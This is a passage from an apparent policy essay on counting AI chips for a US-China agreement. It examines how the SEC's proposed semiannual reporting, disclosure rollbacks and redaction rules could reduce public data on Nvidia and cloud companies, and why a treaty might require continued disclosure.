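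That gives the two governments roughly similar kinds of information to exchange. The United States could disclose its classified total in return for Huawei's production figures and China's military total. Each side would give up a real secret, which answers part of the bargaining objection. The exchange would be of limited use unless inspectors or a neutral monitor could test at least some of the figures.

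### Could the openness be withdrawn?

The United States could make its companies less transparent without breaking any treaty, because the current disclosure rules exist for investors. The most immediate possibility is the SEC's plan to let companies report every six months, which Knowledge at Wharton still described as a proposal in late November 2026. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) presented the change as a way to encourage companies to go public and stay public by letting them and their investors choose how often to report.

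MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* cited a tracker by an Ohio State University accounting professor, who found that, as of August 8, 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan. The SEC has to consider comments but doesn't have to follow the majority. Very few people would make the decision. Andrew Behar (2026) notes in *A one-person quorum*, an opinion piece critical of the SEC, that the agency has had only two of its five commissioners since October 2. Under a September rule change, one commissioner can act alone if the other is disqualified from a matter.

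The largest technology companies are not the obvious users of the option to report semiannually. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026), the SEC's example of a company that might benefit is a biotechnology firm with no revenue yet. The law firm adds that loan agreements may prevent some companies from switching. Deloitte explains that the SEC has also asked whether to limit the option to certain groups, such as smaller companies. Limiting it to smaller companies would leave Nvidia and the hyperscalers filing quarterly.

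The proposal would not affect earnings releases, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, so Nvidia could still announce results every quarter. But a cloud company that filed half-yearly would have an official cash flow statement covering six months, so analysts might no longer see its quarterly capital expenditure unless it published the figure voluntarily.

Half-yearly reporting would barely affect an annual comparison between a declaration and a chip designer's revenue, because the 10-K would remain, but it would make early warning harder. If Nvidia published nothing between half-yearly reports, it could sell about 3 million chips at its mid-2026 rate before outsiders saw any revenue from them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large investors such as pension funds, argues more generally in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting*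 (2026) that fewer company reports would make it harder to identify trends in time.

Half-yearly reporting is part of a wider effort to reduce disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan* reports that Atkins has complained of "an avalanche" of insignificant information. Behar expects a sweeping rewrite of Regulation S-K, the SEC rules that govern much of what companies write outside their financial statements. A rewrite could let Nvidia explain less about its business and its dependence on particular customers. It wouldn't by itself remove segment revenue or the 10 percent customer figure, because accounting standards also require both.

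A company that files an important contract with the SEC can already black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission in advance, though it must mark the omissions, and SEC staff can ask to see the full text. A chip supply contract could therefore appear without its prices or quantities, the terms that would be most useful for counting chips. The company can't use this rule to leave the sales out of its reported revenue.

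A complete withdrawal would be much harder. Investors would object if Nvidia stopped reporting its revenue, and lenders would probably charge more. TSMC has to publish monthly sales under Taiwanese law, not SEC rules, so the US government would need other governments to restrict what their companies disclose too. Otherwise, outsiders could still follow much of the supply chain.

If the companies did stop disclosing, China's knowledge would soon be outdated. At 2.5-fold growth a year, today's chips would be 40 percent of the stock after one year and 16 percent after two. An agreement could slow that growth, but it would be unwise to depend on rules that the SEC can change for unrelated reasons.

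A treaty could instead require each state to keep providing specified figures, whatever its securities laws say. If the United States then stopped, China would see an obvious breach. Without that requirement, Beijing could mistake an SEC rule change meant to save companies money for preparation to hide chips. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask the United States to commit to continuing disclosure, even though they can already read Nvidia's results for free.
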